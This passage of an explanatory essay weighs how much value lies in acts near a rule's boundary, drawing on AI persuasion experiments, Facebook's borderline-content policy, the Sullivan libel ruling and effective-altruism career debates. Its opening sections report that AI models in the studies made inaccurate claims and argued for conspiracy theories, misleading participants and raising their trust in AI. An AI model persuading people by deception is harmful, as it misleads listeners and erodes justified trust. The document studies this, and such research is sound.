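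In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI had instructions to describe concretely what a donation achieves. Its persuasion was not fully frank, because participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine, and the AI in the opinion experiments didn't always tell the truth.

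The researchers checked accuracy with an automated system that extracted each factual claim and compared it with information on the web. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

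A false claim seems to persuade about as well as a true one, so lying would help mainly by giving a speaker more to say. A model that knows a subject well may have more true things to say than a listener can take in, and would gain little from making up false ones. Someone defending a false theory runs out of true things to say much sooner, which is consistent with the accuracy rule hindering them more than someone defending a true one.

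The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. It became 4.2 points less persuasive and did no better than the debaters. By then, the debaters had received eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

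Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave listeners less chance to weigh each claim and think of objections. If many true claims delivered quickly overwhelm someone's judgement, that is close to manipulation, even though none of the claims is deceptive. A limit on length and speed would then be a safety margin, but one that sacrifices much of the AI's persuasive effect, since it removed about 30% of an effect of roughly 14 points. If the claims instead persuade because they give people good reasons, delivering them this way is honest persuasion, and the limit withholds useful information. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right. Listeners said they learned much less from the slower AI, but they also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

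### When the persuader's gain is the listener's loss

All these experiments measure success from the persuader's side, which can be misleading. For example, a seller makes watch cases for £10 each and sells them for £25, so the seller's accounts show the same £15 gain from every sale. An accurate pitch persuades Ann, who finds the case worth £40. She gains £15, and overall value rises by £30. A false statement about the material persuades Ben, who finds the case worth only £5. He loses £20, and overall value falls by £5.

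In an election, one candidate's extra votes come from another's total, so a more persuasive campaign has no obvious overall value. If both candidates use the same AI, the gains may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues used political issues balanced between left and right in their 2025 experiments, and a shift of ten points towards an assigned position is neither good nor bad in itself. A donation can raise overall value, depending on what the charity does with the money.

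The conspiracy experiments allow a better judgement because almost all the theories were false. Suppose that equal numbers of people hear each side from the standard model. Belief falls by 12.9 points among those who hear the case against a theory and rises by 11.9 among those who hear the case for it, a net movement towards the truth of 1.0 point per pair of listeners. Under the accuracy rule, belief falls by 11.0 points and rises by 4.6, a net movement of 6.4. The public benefits because the rule removes most of the influence of those who promote conspiracy theories.

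### Trust and the risk of exposure

A persuader who expects to meet the same listener again has a selfish reason to stay honest. Let *g* be the extra profit from a lie, *q* the chance that the customer finds out, and *V* the profit from future business that would then be lost. The lie pays only if

*g* > *q* × *V*.

The seller made £15 by deceiving Ben. If Ben would otherwise bring in another £60 over the years, the lie is profitable only if the chance that he discovers it is below 25%. He will probably discover it when the case arrives and isn't silicone. El and Zou's experiment left out this stage, since nobody received a product. They asked real people which description made them more likely to buy, and 56.2% of the choices went to the trained model's version.

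People are much less likely to discover deception in politics, and in the first of the 2026 conspiracy experiments, misleading people earned slightly more trust in the short run than correcting them. Participants' trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a model argued for a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 points after it argued against one. Those who heard the case for a theory also rated the arguments as stronger and the AI as more collaborative.

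Exposing the deception quickly reversed its effect on belief. After the first experiment, participants learned that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. A promoter whose lies were exposed would therefore have done better to say nothing. Participants rated their trust in the AI before the correction, so the ratings don't show whether they still trusted it once they knew it had misled them.

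Honest persuasion also had an advantage when people decided what to share. In the experiment with four newer models, Costello and colleagues asked participants to draft a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. Among participants who heard the case against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. Among those who heard the case in favour, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by less than 9 points with every model, even though three of the four models changed private belief a great deal. People may be more careful about what they say in public, where a false claim can damage their reputation. The posts were only an exercise, but the result gives someone who wants a message to spread some reason to prefer a true one.

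It is harder to say whether honest persuasion lasts longer. In the 2024 experiments, belief in conspiracy theories was still lower after two months. In the 2026 political experiments, the AI's effect on opinion shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. These studies differ in topic, audience and delay. Researchers also can't easily measure how long a false belief lasts, because they have a duty to correct any they create before the participant leaves.

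An AI company has more to lose than most persuaders if its deception is exposed. Suppose only one deceptive conversation in 100,000 leads to a public scandal. A canvasser who lies on a few thousand doorsteps will probably not cause one, but a model that lies in a million conversations almost certainly will (the probability is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or over 99.99%). The scandal would also affect the model's other customers. The developer therefore has a reason to require honest persuasion, even when a campaign that uses the model for only a week would make more by lying.

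## Social media posts and press criticism

Social networks reward posts that get a reaction, whether or not they persuade anybody. Mark Zuckerberg (2018), who runs Facebook, claimed in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* that the closer a post comes to breaking the site's rules, the more people engage with it on average, for example by commenting or sharing. He said this happens wherever Facebook draws the line, and even when people say afterwards that they didn't like the post.

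If engagement measures value, this strongly supports claim B, that acts near the boundary hold a disproportionately large share of the value. American libel law deals with criticism of officials that a court might find false, which is another kind of speech near a boundary. The usual worry there is that speakers stay too far from the boundary.

### The curve and the evidence for it

Zuckerberg illustrated his claim with a graph of engagement against how close a post comes to breaking the rules. The curve is low for harmless posts and rises steeply just before the line where Facebook starts removing posts. Packt Hub's *Facebook plans to change its algorithm to demote borderline content* reproduces this graph and a second one showing the pattern Facebook wanted, in which engagement falls as posts approach the line.

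Zuckerberg cited Facebook's research but gave no sample size, no method for scoring how close a post was to the line, and no figure for the rise in engagement. His two examples were photos that nearly count as nudity and offensive posts that fall just short of Facebook's definition of hate speech. He said the pattern held for almost every category of content. On a press call that day, transcribed in Facebook (2018), he said slightly more cautiously that the pattern "seems to be true" wherever the company sets its policies. Outsiders can't check any of this, but Facebook had little reason to invent a finding that made its product look bad.

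Two mechanisms could produce such a curve. People may enjoy watching someone nearly break a rule, in which case the peak would move whenever Facebook moved the rule. Or engagement may rise with how shocking a post is, including among the posts that Facebook removes. The most engaging posts left up would then be those just within the rules. Facebook could distinguish between these explanations by comparing how much engagement the same kind of post got before and after a rule change, but Zuckerberg reported no such comparison.

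### Making it unprofitable to approach the line

Some people told Zuckerberg that Facebook should prohibit more posts. He replied that this is sometimes worth considering but leaves the incentive in place, because people who want attention will post right up to the new limit. Facebook instead trained AI systems to recognize borderline posts and show them to fewer people.

A made-up example shows how this changes what a poster wants to do.

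| Post | Reactions per 1,000 viewers | Reactions with 10,000 viewers | Viewers after the penalty | Reactions after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 200 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Provocative | 40 | 400 | 6,000 | 240 |
| Just inside the rules | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Without the penalty, a post just inside the rules gets the most reactions. The penalty makes the provocative post do best instead, so going further loses reactions. The penalty has to be steep, because the third post gets reactions at two and a half times the rate of the second. Facebook must cut the third post's audience to less than 40% of the second's for it to get fewer reactions.

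These posts stay up and anyone who looks for them can still find them, whereas the safety margins around AI models block near-boundary requests altogether. But the penalty also reduces the audience of people who post close to the line for good reasons, such as a photographer documenting a war, because the software classifies the picture without taking her purpose into account.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, later dropped its general penalty for borderline content. According to its *Content Distribution Guidelines*, it removed the guideline in October 2023 and turned to personalized ranking. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, updated in July 2025, says that the company makes such posts less visible to people who prefer not to see them. The people most likely to react can still see these posts, so posting close to the line is probably advantageous again, at least in part.

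### Whether people value what they react to

Zuckerberg's remark that people engage with posts they don't like suggests that engagement is a poor measure of value. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking, which predicts what a user will engage with, would have shown each of 806 American users. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

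Tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the other feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the other feed. Partisanship and hostility towards political opponents were each 0.24 standard deviations higher, and users felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets. Yet they did not prefer the political tweets the ranking chose. When Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets each user most wanted to see, it was less angry, partisan and hostile, though it may also have contained more opinions the user already shared.

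Survey answers aren't a perfect measure of what people want either. A user may say she wants fewer quarrels because it sounds better, and Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. But Milli and colleagues also cite a workshop at which 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that using survey answers in the ranking can help keep users. That would be surprising if people gave those answers only because they sounded good.

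In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about personal values such as caring and tradition, and found a similar gap. The values in posts from accounts a user followed correlated with the user's own at 0.30, while the values the ranking promoted correlated weakly and negatively, at −0.15. A repeat of the study again found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a very slight positive one for Republicans.

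Part of the explanation may be that the ranking weights replies heavily. The posts that users liked or shared fitted their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to hardly did, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X's ranking can count a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. However, Epstein and colleagues had only 961 reactions from 149 people and did not test whether the replies cause the mismatch.

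Neither study measured how close posts were to breaking the platform's rules, so they can't confirm Zuckerberg's curve. But they cast doubt on whether the curve shows which posts are most valuable. Near-boundary posts may well get more than their share of attention, and a platform can sell that attention to advertisers, but viewers often don't want the posts they react to. Even the platform may lose in the long run, since Zuckerberg thought sensational posts made Facebook's services worse.

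### Mistaken removals at Meta

A platform that tries to catch every forbidden post will also remove permitted ones. Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that in December 2024, when it was removing millions of posts a day, one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes.

Zuckerberg announced a change of course in a January 2025 video, transcribed in full in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2025). Meta would end its fact-checking program in the United States and drop some restrictions on what people could say about subjects such as immigration and gender. It would use automatic filters only for illegal and very serious violations, and would require much higher confidence before removing a post. For lesser violations, it would wait for a complaint. He called this a trade-off and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent people's posts.

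The first part of this plan moved the boundary by permitting some posts that had been forbidden. The higher confidence threshold did not change the rules but reduced the safety margin around them. Critics and supporters often discuss the two changes together, although someone could reasonably want both strict rules and few mistaken removals.

Meta reported in May 2025 that it had halved its mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March. That alone doesn't show that its judgement improved, because a company that removes half as many posts will make half as many mistakes even if its judgement is no better. Social Media Today complains that Meta now lets through harmful posts its systems could detect and presents this as an improvement.

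The share of removals that are correct is a better measure of judgement. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives this share as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026, compared with the 80% to 90% implied by the estimate for December 2024. Meta's decisions therefore seem to have become somewhat more accurate. But a filter that removed only the most blatant posts could score 100% and still miss most violations.

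Meta tracks the violations it misses by measuring prevalence, which Meta (2023) described to US senators as the share of all views that go to posts that break the rules. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% three months later, and was 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes part of the first rise to its efforts to make fewer mistakes and the latest rise to world events. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes another rise mostly to changes in how reviewers label posts. The new policy therefore explains some of the increase, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

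Critics accuse Meta of both leaving up hateful posts and removing legitimate ones. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram as hateful or extremist, and Instagram removed 19 of them, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). The League chose and judged these items itself, so some may have been within Instagram's rules. In bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), Meta employees complain that new AI moderators remove legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English. Meta says that in its tests these systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and caught 10% more violations.

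All these figures count posts without measuring their value, so a wrongly removed video of police violence counts the same as a wrongly removed holiday photo.

### The Montgomery police commissioner

The most important American case on mistaken criticism concerned police violence. In March 1960, *The New York Times* printed a full-page advertisement asking for donations to defend Martin Luther King Jr. and describing attacks on civil rights protesters in the South. Several details were wrong. The advertisement said that armed police had ringed a college campus in Montgomery, Alabama, when they had only gathered near it in large numbers. It also said that the authorities had arrested King seven times, when they had arrested him four times.

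L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for libel, although the advertisement didn't name him. Under Alabama law, the newspaper could defend itself only by proving that its statements were true in every detail. The jury awarded Sullivan the full $500,000 he had asked for, even though only about 35 copies of the paper had gone to his county. Other officials also sued, and by 1964 the *Times* faced eleven libel suits in Alabama for a total of $5.6 million.

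The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It ruled that an official can win damages for a false statement about his official conduct only if he proves "actual malice". The term means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the speaker acted out of spite.

Justice William Brennan, who wrote the opinion, argued that free speech needs "breathing space" because people will make some errors in any free debate. If the law punished every error, critics would also withhold true statements, because they might be unable to prove them in court or afford to try. Quoting an earlier case, he wrote that such critics "steer far wider of the unlawful zone".

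Brennan had used that phrase a year earlier in *NAACP v. Button* (1963). Virginia had tried to apply its rules against soliciting legal business to the NAACP, a civil rights organization that was looking for people willing to challenge school segregation in court. The Supreme Court decided that such a broad and vague law could scare people away from lawful activity even if the state seldom enforced it. Brennan wrote that when a government regulates so close to free speech, its rules must be narrow and specific.

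In *Sullivan*, the Court allowed some harmful statements so that fewer valuable ones would be lost. This "breathing space" is the opposite of a safety margin, which rules out some harmless actions to prevent harmful ones.

### Schauer's argument about fear

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer worked out the reasoning in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), starting from the point that laws are supposed to deter people. If a newspaper decides not to invent a story about a bribe because it fears a libel suit, the law is working as intended.

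Judges and juries make mistakes, and a defendant who wins may still have large legal bills, so an editor can't be sure that a true article is safe to print. A cautious editor will sometimes drop it. Schauer calls this a chilling effect, meaning that a law deters protected speech it wasn't aimed at.

The argument so far would apply to almost any law. Schauer adds that no legal system can get rid of both kinds of mistake, because a rule that makes it harder to punish true statements also makes it harder to punish false ones. Somebody has to decide which mistake is worse, and he argues that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, has already settled that suppressing protected speech is worse than letting unprotected speech go unpunished. Criminal courts make a similar choice when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which lets some guilty people go free. He concludes that libel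 law should favour the speaker, even if that protects some statements of no value.

Suppose a newspaper expects to make $5,000 from a true article about a mayor who takes bribes. If there is a 10% chance that a jury will wrongly find the article false and award the mayor $500,000, the expected loss is $50,000, so the newspaper doesn't print it. If the mayor has to prove actual malice and the chance falls to 0.5%, the expected loss is $2,500, so the newspaper prints it. If printing the article would save the city $200,000 in crooked contracts, then without the actual malice requirement the public loses that $200,000, while the newspaper loses at most $5,000.

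This gap between private and overall value helps explain why uncertainty keeps editors from publishing, even though it can lead a business to break the law. The business keeps most of the profit from its aggressive conduct, but the newspaper gets only a small part of the benefit of exposing a bribe.

The value of the lost speech matters a great deal. The same risk would have stopped an article about the mayor's taste in wallpaper, but the public would have lost almost nothing. The number of errors that get through with the true articles also matters. If each true article is worth $200,000 to the public and each honest error does $100,000 of harm, protecting both is worthwhile only if there is more than one true article for every two errors.

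Nobody can count the articles that editors decided not to print. In a 2004 comparison, Chris Dent and Andrew Kenyon found that American newspapers made defamatory allegations against politicians and companies more often than Australian newspapers, which had less legal protection. This fits Schauer's argument, but the two countries' newspapers differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show how many of the extra allegations were true.

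### Objections to the *Sullivan* rule

The rule harms people who are falsely accused. An official who can prove that a story was false and ended his career still gets nothing if the newspaper was merely careless. Since 1967, the rule has also applied to public figures outside government, such as celebrities.

Justice Byron White had joined the 1964 decision, but by 1985 he thought the Court had struck the wrong balance. He argued that when officials lose because they can't prove actual malice, the public may go on believing the false story. He suggested that the Court could have limited damages instead. In the example of the mayor, a cap of $20,000 would reduce the expected loss to $2,000, so the newspaper would still print the true article, at least if its legal costs were small. A mayor who had been falsely accused could get a verdict that cleared his name.

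Two of the current justices have also called for the Court to reconsider the rule. Clarence Thomas wrote in 2019 that it has no basis in the original meaning of the Constitution. Neil Gorsuch argued in 2021 that it now rewards publishers for not checking their facts, since it is hard to prove that someone knew a story was false if he never looked into it. He noted that trials over media publications, including libel trials, had fallen from an average of 27 a year in the 1980s to three in 2018. The drop may mean that injured people have given up, but also that more cases settle or that judges dismiss weak ones sooner.

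Publishers who ignore the truth can still pay heavily under the *Sullivan* rule. In 2023 Fox News paid $787.5 million to settle a suit by the voting-machine company Dominion, after internal messages showed that people at the network doubted the election claims it was broadcasting. In March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the casino developer Steve Wynn's request to overturn *Sullivan*, which left the rule in force.

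### Why moving the line helped the press

Zuckerberg's objection to moving the line is that people who want attention go right up to it wherever it is, so moving it changes which posts they make but not how close they come. This doesn't apply to an editor who fears a lawsuit, because she stops some way short of the line, and its position determines what she gives up. In Alabama before 1964, the line ran between statements she could prove and statements she couldn't, so keeping her distance meant giving up true stories. The Supreme Court then moved the line so that it ruled out only deliberate or reckless falsehoods. If she keeps the same distance now, she mostly gives up statements she has reason to doubt. Gorsuch complains that some publishers no longer keep any distance.

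A photo that barely complies with Facebook's nudity rule is close to a boundary, and so is a true report of a bribe that an editor can barely prove. The photo gets attention, but many viewers don't value it, and little is lost if fewer people see it. The report may be the most valuable thing the newspaper prints all year. Facebook carries both, and a filter that measures only how close a post is to breaking the rules would treat them alike.

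## Donations and careers

Someone who wants to do as much good as possible can choose among thousands of charities and hundreds of careers. The law permits nearly all of them, so the boundary that matters is mostly the moral one against harming or deceiving some people to help others. Effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to look for the best ways of helping, have argued about this boundary for years. If giving up acts near the boundary means losing much of the value (claim C), altruists who avoid those acts do far less good than those who are willing to take them.

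### The best buys in global health

In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord compared 108 health programmes using estimates from a standard reference work, the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*. The estimates measure health losses in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which add the years of life lost to a condition to the years lived with a disability, with the latter weighted by the disability's severity. If deafness has a weight of 0.333, a disease that makes someone deaf for the last ten years of life and kills him five years early causes 5 + 10 × 0.333 = 8.33 DALYs.

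The programmes prevented between 0.02 and 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5. The best programme therefore did 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one and 15,000 times as much as the worst. If money were split equally among all 108, the top fifth would produce 80% of the benefit. Even among programmes for HIV and AIDS, teaching high-risk groups how to avoid HIV did 1,400 times as much good per dollar as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that often affects people with AIDS.

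The list also includes condoms, which some religious donors object to, but none of these programmes helps one person by harming another. Ord says that choosing the best of them does not conflict with anyone's rights. A donor can do many times more good without going near a moral boundary.

The true differences are probably smaller than these figures suggest. In any long list of rough estimates, the top entry is likely to be there partly because of an error in its favour. In one clear case, GiveWell, which evaluates charities, reported in 2011 that mistakes in the reference work had made a treatment for intestinal worms look about 100 times too cheap. Correcting them raised the estimated cost of preventing a DALY from $3.41 to $326. In Ord's units, the treatment fell from about 290, near the top of his range, to about 3, below the median.

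Ord allows for such errors, noting that if the best programmes were ten times worse than they looked and the worst ten times better, a factor of 150 would still separate them. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, later collected similar studies from several fields. In 2023 he guessed that using data to choose within a field does perhaps three to ten times as much good as choosing at random. His figure is lower than Ord's 60 partly because he compares with a random choice, which is occasionally excellent and so does more good on average than the median programme.

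Even a factor of three is a large gain for an afternoon's reading. But a list of only clearly permitted programmes can't show whether something near the boundary would do more good.

### Taking a harmful job to give the money away

A career offers more opportunities to approach the boundary. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could either work for a charity on $50,000 a year or earn $150,000 elsewhere, live on $50,000 and donate the rest. He guesses that a typical graduate who donates could pay for two charity workers, at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. He also guesses that half the good she would have done as a charity worker would happen anyway, because the charity would hire someone else. On these guesses, her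 donations would do 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times the good she would have added by working for the charity.

MacAskill calls this the Weak Claim, and it covers only jobs that nobody would object to, such as engineering or flying aircraft. His Strong Claim is that it is often better still to take a morally controversial job, for example at an oil company, if it pays more. He expects such jobs to pay more because fewer people want them. If such a job paid Sophie $180,000, she could give away $130,000 instead of $100,000, so turning it down would reduce her donations by 23%. That loss is substantial, but much smaller than the tenfold difference that choosing a better charity makes.

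The obvious objection is that the oil company harms people. MacAskill answers with the argument from replaceability. If Sophie turns the job down, another engineer takes it and the company emits just as much carbon dioxide. If she takes it, nobody is worse off, and the people her donations help are better off. She might even reduce emissions, since she cares about them and her replacement probably wouldn't. MacAskill's model is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jewish workers.

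A trader who speculates on wheat is a harder case for MacAskill. She and her replacement would make different trades, so her choice changes who gets hurt. He replies that she doesn't intend the harm. He compares her to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one, provided she does less damage than her replacement would. If she does as much or more, her donations have to do far more good than her trading does harm. He excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract killing.

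MacAskill assumes that Sophie's replacement at a charity would be a little less capable, because the charity picked her first, but his argument doesn't treat harmful jobs the same way. An oil company also picks the better engineer first, and that engineer may well find more oil than her replacement would. Few employees can copy Schindler, because a trader who avoids the most damaging trades may lose the bonus she meant to donate.

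Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that replacement happens in a chain. The engineer who takes Sophie's place leaves a job that somebody else must fill, and so on, and each step has consequences. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) plays down the charity's earlier use of the replaceability argument and adds that people who are well suited to a job are probably not especially replaceable. Sophie therefore can't assume that all the harm would happen without her.

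### Five reasons against harmful jobs

MacAskill also co-wrote 80,000 Hours' much more cautious *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, first published in 2017. It advises against seriously harmful careers in the vast majority of cases, even for someone who cares only about consequences, and gives five reasons.

The first is that the job may violate somebody's rights, as a surgeon would by killing one patient and using his organs to save five others. This rules out particular acts more than whole industries. Before the financial crisis, some lenders sold mortgages to people who probably couldn't afford them and hid the risk, which was deception. A hedge fund that profits at the expense of other professional investors is more like a poker player who wins money from a friend, which doesn't violate the friend's rights.

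The second reason is that a disreputable job can do hidden harm. It can damage the reputation of the altruist's movement, wear down her character, exhaust her or encourage less generous people to follow her. The third reason is that she has probably overestimated the benefits. Suppose she expects a harmful job to do 100 units of good and 40 of harm, and a harmless job to do 50 units of good. The harmful job looks better, by 60 to 50. But if each job does only half the good she expects, while the harm is as bad as she thought, the harmless job is better, by 25 to 10.

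The fourth reason is that she may be wrong about ethics. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers, 23.6% leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only results matter, and 25.9% towards deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they bring about the best result. Someone who is unsure which is right has a reason to avoid acts that deontologists condemn. It is unclear how strong this reason is, because there is no agreed way to weigh a wrong on one theory against a benefit on the other. She also needs the cooperation of people who hold other views.

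The last reason, that there is usually a harmless job nearby that is almost as good, bears most directly on claim C. For example, venture capital pays very well and doesn't require anyone to mislead customers. But 80,000 Hours calls this a guess, and it conflicts with MacAskill's point that controversial jobs pay more because people avoid them. Both may be true in different industries, but how much a scrupulous person gives up depends on the difference in pay, which neither source estimates.

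80,000 Hours gives the example of a financier who earns $200,000 a year and donates $50,000 of it to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. It estimates that each dollar does as much good as $80 handed to random Americans, so the gift is worth $4 million, or about seven lives a year. It puts the harm done by an average finance worker at roughly $70,000, which makes the benefit 57 times the harm. If she gave to a charity that did no more good than handing cash to random Americans, her $50,000 wouldn't make up for the harm.

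According to the article's rough reading of the philosophical literature, most people accept serious harm when the benefits are about 100 times as large, though some would accept 10 times and others would demand 1,000. Two to five times may be enough when the harm is only a side effect. But the financier's ratio of 57 overstates the benefit of taking the job. If a harmless job would have let the financier give $35,000, the finance job adds only $15,000 in donations, and the ratio falls to 17.

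That is still a wide margin, so if only consequences count, the case against an ordinary finance job depends mainly on hidden harms. Suppose her work has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a scandal. The scandal would have to reduce donations to equally good charities by about $15 million to cancel out her extra $15,000. A scandal involving an unknown trader is unlikely to do that much damage, though one involving a famous trader could do far more.

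### Karnofsky's warning and the FTX fraud

In September 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published an essay called *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He argued that a person who maximizes one thing will sacrifice everything else for it, which is dangerous unless she is sure she has chosen the right thing, and that nobody can be sure what "the most good" is. He thought effective altruists had mostly avoided trouble because they were more moderate in practice than their central idea implied.

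Two months later FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had gone into finance to give his earnings away, partly on MacAskill's advice, and had become one of the movement's largest donors. He had used billions of dollars in customer deposits to support his own trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

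Taking customers' money is well outside what is permitted, so the fraud is no evidence about the value of near-boundary acts. It shows how large the hidden harms can be, since it damaged the reputation of people who had nothing to do with it. It also fits Karnofsky's worry that someone who treats every rule as one more consideration to weigh may not stop at the boundary. But it is one case, and many fraudsters have had no theory about doing good. The acts 80,000 Hours now rules out include committing fraud while earning to give and withholding important negative facts to make a stronger pitch for a charity.

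### How the spread of value matters

Karnofsky's warning implies that the harder someone searches for the best option, the more likely she is to end up somewhere dangerous. Whether this is true depends on how value is spread. Suppose that 5% of options are near the boundary, and let *R* be the chance that one of them clears some high bar divided by the chance that an ordinary option does. The near-boundary share of the options above the bar is then

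0.05*R* ÷ (0.05*R* + 0.95).

If value follows a bell curve, and near-boundary options are on average one standard deviation better, *R* grows as the bar rises. If the bar is three standard deviations above the average for ordinary options, an ordinary option has a 0.135% chance of clearing it and a near-boundary option has a 2.28% chance, so *R* is about 17. If the bar is five standard deviations above that average, *R* is about 110. A more demanding search is therefore more likely to end near the boundary.

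Some quantities, including large fortunes, roughly follow a Pareto distribution instead. The chance of exceeding a value *v* is then proportional to 1/*v*ᵅ, and a smaller exponent α means more extreme values at the top. If near-boundary options are worth twice as much as others, *R* is 2ᵅ however high the bar is, so searching harder doesn't make the best option more likely to lie near the boundary. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of value follows a bell curve, is an intermediate case.

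| Spread of value | Advantage of near-boundary options | Their share above 3 standard deviations | Their share above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | One standard deviation | 47% | 85% |
| Lognormal | Twice the value | 16% | 29% |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | Twice the value | 30% at any high bar | 30% |
| Pareto, exponent 1 | Twice the value | 9.5% at any high bar | 9.5% |

(For the lognormal, the standard deviations are those of the logarithm. Its spread is set so that the top fifth of options produce 80% of the value, as in Ord's data.)

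Ord didn't fit a curve to his 108 programmes. With the 80% figure held fixed, the best of 108 options would typically be about 66 times as good as the median under a lognormal distribution and about 43 times as good under a Pareto distribution, so his figure of 60 is compatible with either. A bell curve is clearly wrong for health programmes, so Karnofsky's warning may apply less strongly there than in fields where options differ only moderately.

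Avoiding near-boundary options may lose little value even if they make up a large share of the best options. In the bell-curve case, an ordinary option is worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. With 10,000 options, the best is typically worth about 18.2, or about 17.6 if the 500 near-boundary options are excluded, a loss of 3%. In the Pareto cases the loss is about 10%, even though Claim A, that the single best act is near the boundary, is true less often than under the bell curve.

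These results depend on the assumed advantage. If options near the boundary had a smaller exponent than ordinary ones, they would dominate the top of a Pareto distribution too, and avoiding them could lose most of the value. Nobody seems to have measured this for charities or careers.

### Whether any act is clearly permitted

The discussion so far has assumed that a large range of acts is clearly permitted. But 80,000 Hours points out that every career does some harm. Doctors sometimes make fatal mistakes, and harvesting grain for a vegan kills field mice. MacAskill and Mogensen take this idea much further in *The Paralysis Argument* (2019; published in a philosophy journal in 2021).

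Their example is a drive to the supermarket. It slightly delays other drivers, and if one of them conceives a child that day, a different sperm may fertilize the egg, so that a different person is born. Everything this person and her descendants do then follows partly from the drive. Over the centuries, the drive may cause thousands of deaths and prevent about as many, none of which the driver can foresee.

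Most deontologists hold that the reason against causing a harm is stronger than both the reason for providing an equal benefit and the reason against merely allowing the harm. Suppose causing a death counts twice as much as saving a life, and that the drive causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others. The balance is 1,000 − 2 × 1,000 = −1,000, and the benefit of getting a carton of milk is too small to offset it. If the driver stays at home, she merely allows whatever deaths and rescues follow, and these roughly cancel out. She should therefore stay at home, and for the same reason do as little as possible for the rest of her life.

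MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to challenge the two asymmetries. If they are right that the asymmetries imply it, almost no act is clearly permitted, and it makes little sense to ask how much value lies away from the edge.

Three replies in the driver's defense each face a counterexample. The first is that effects nobody could foresee don't count, but ignoring every outcome below some fixed probability would allow someone to press a button whose chance of killing a million people is just below that threshold. The second is that the driver isn't responsible for what other people freely choose to do, which would also excuse an arms dealer who sells to a murderous dictator. The third is that the chain of causes may be too long and tangled for the driver to be responsible, but someone who presses a button on a mysterious machine, knowing it will kill a man,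 has killed him however many parts the machine contains.

*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) reports David O'Brien's suggestion that the strict rule should cover only harm that a person intends or uses as a means. The driver doesn't intend the distant deaths, so she may buy her milk. But the narrower rule would also permit running over one person on the way to rescuing five, which most deontologists want to forbid.

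MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a solution in which people devote their lives to improving the very long-term future, so that the expected benefits outweigh the unforeseen harms. This permits hardly any action that isn't "at the service of posterity". It may not permit even that, because someone who helps humanity survive also helps bring about every harm that later generations do to one another.

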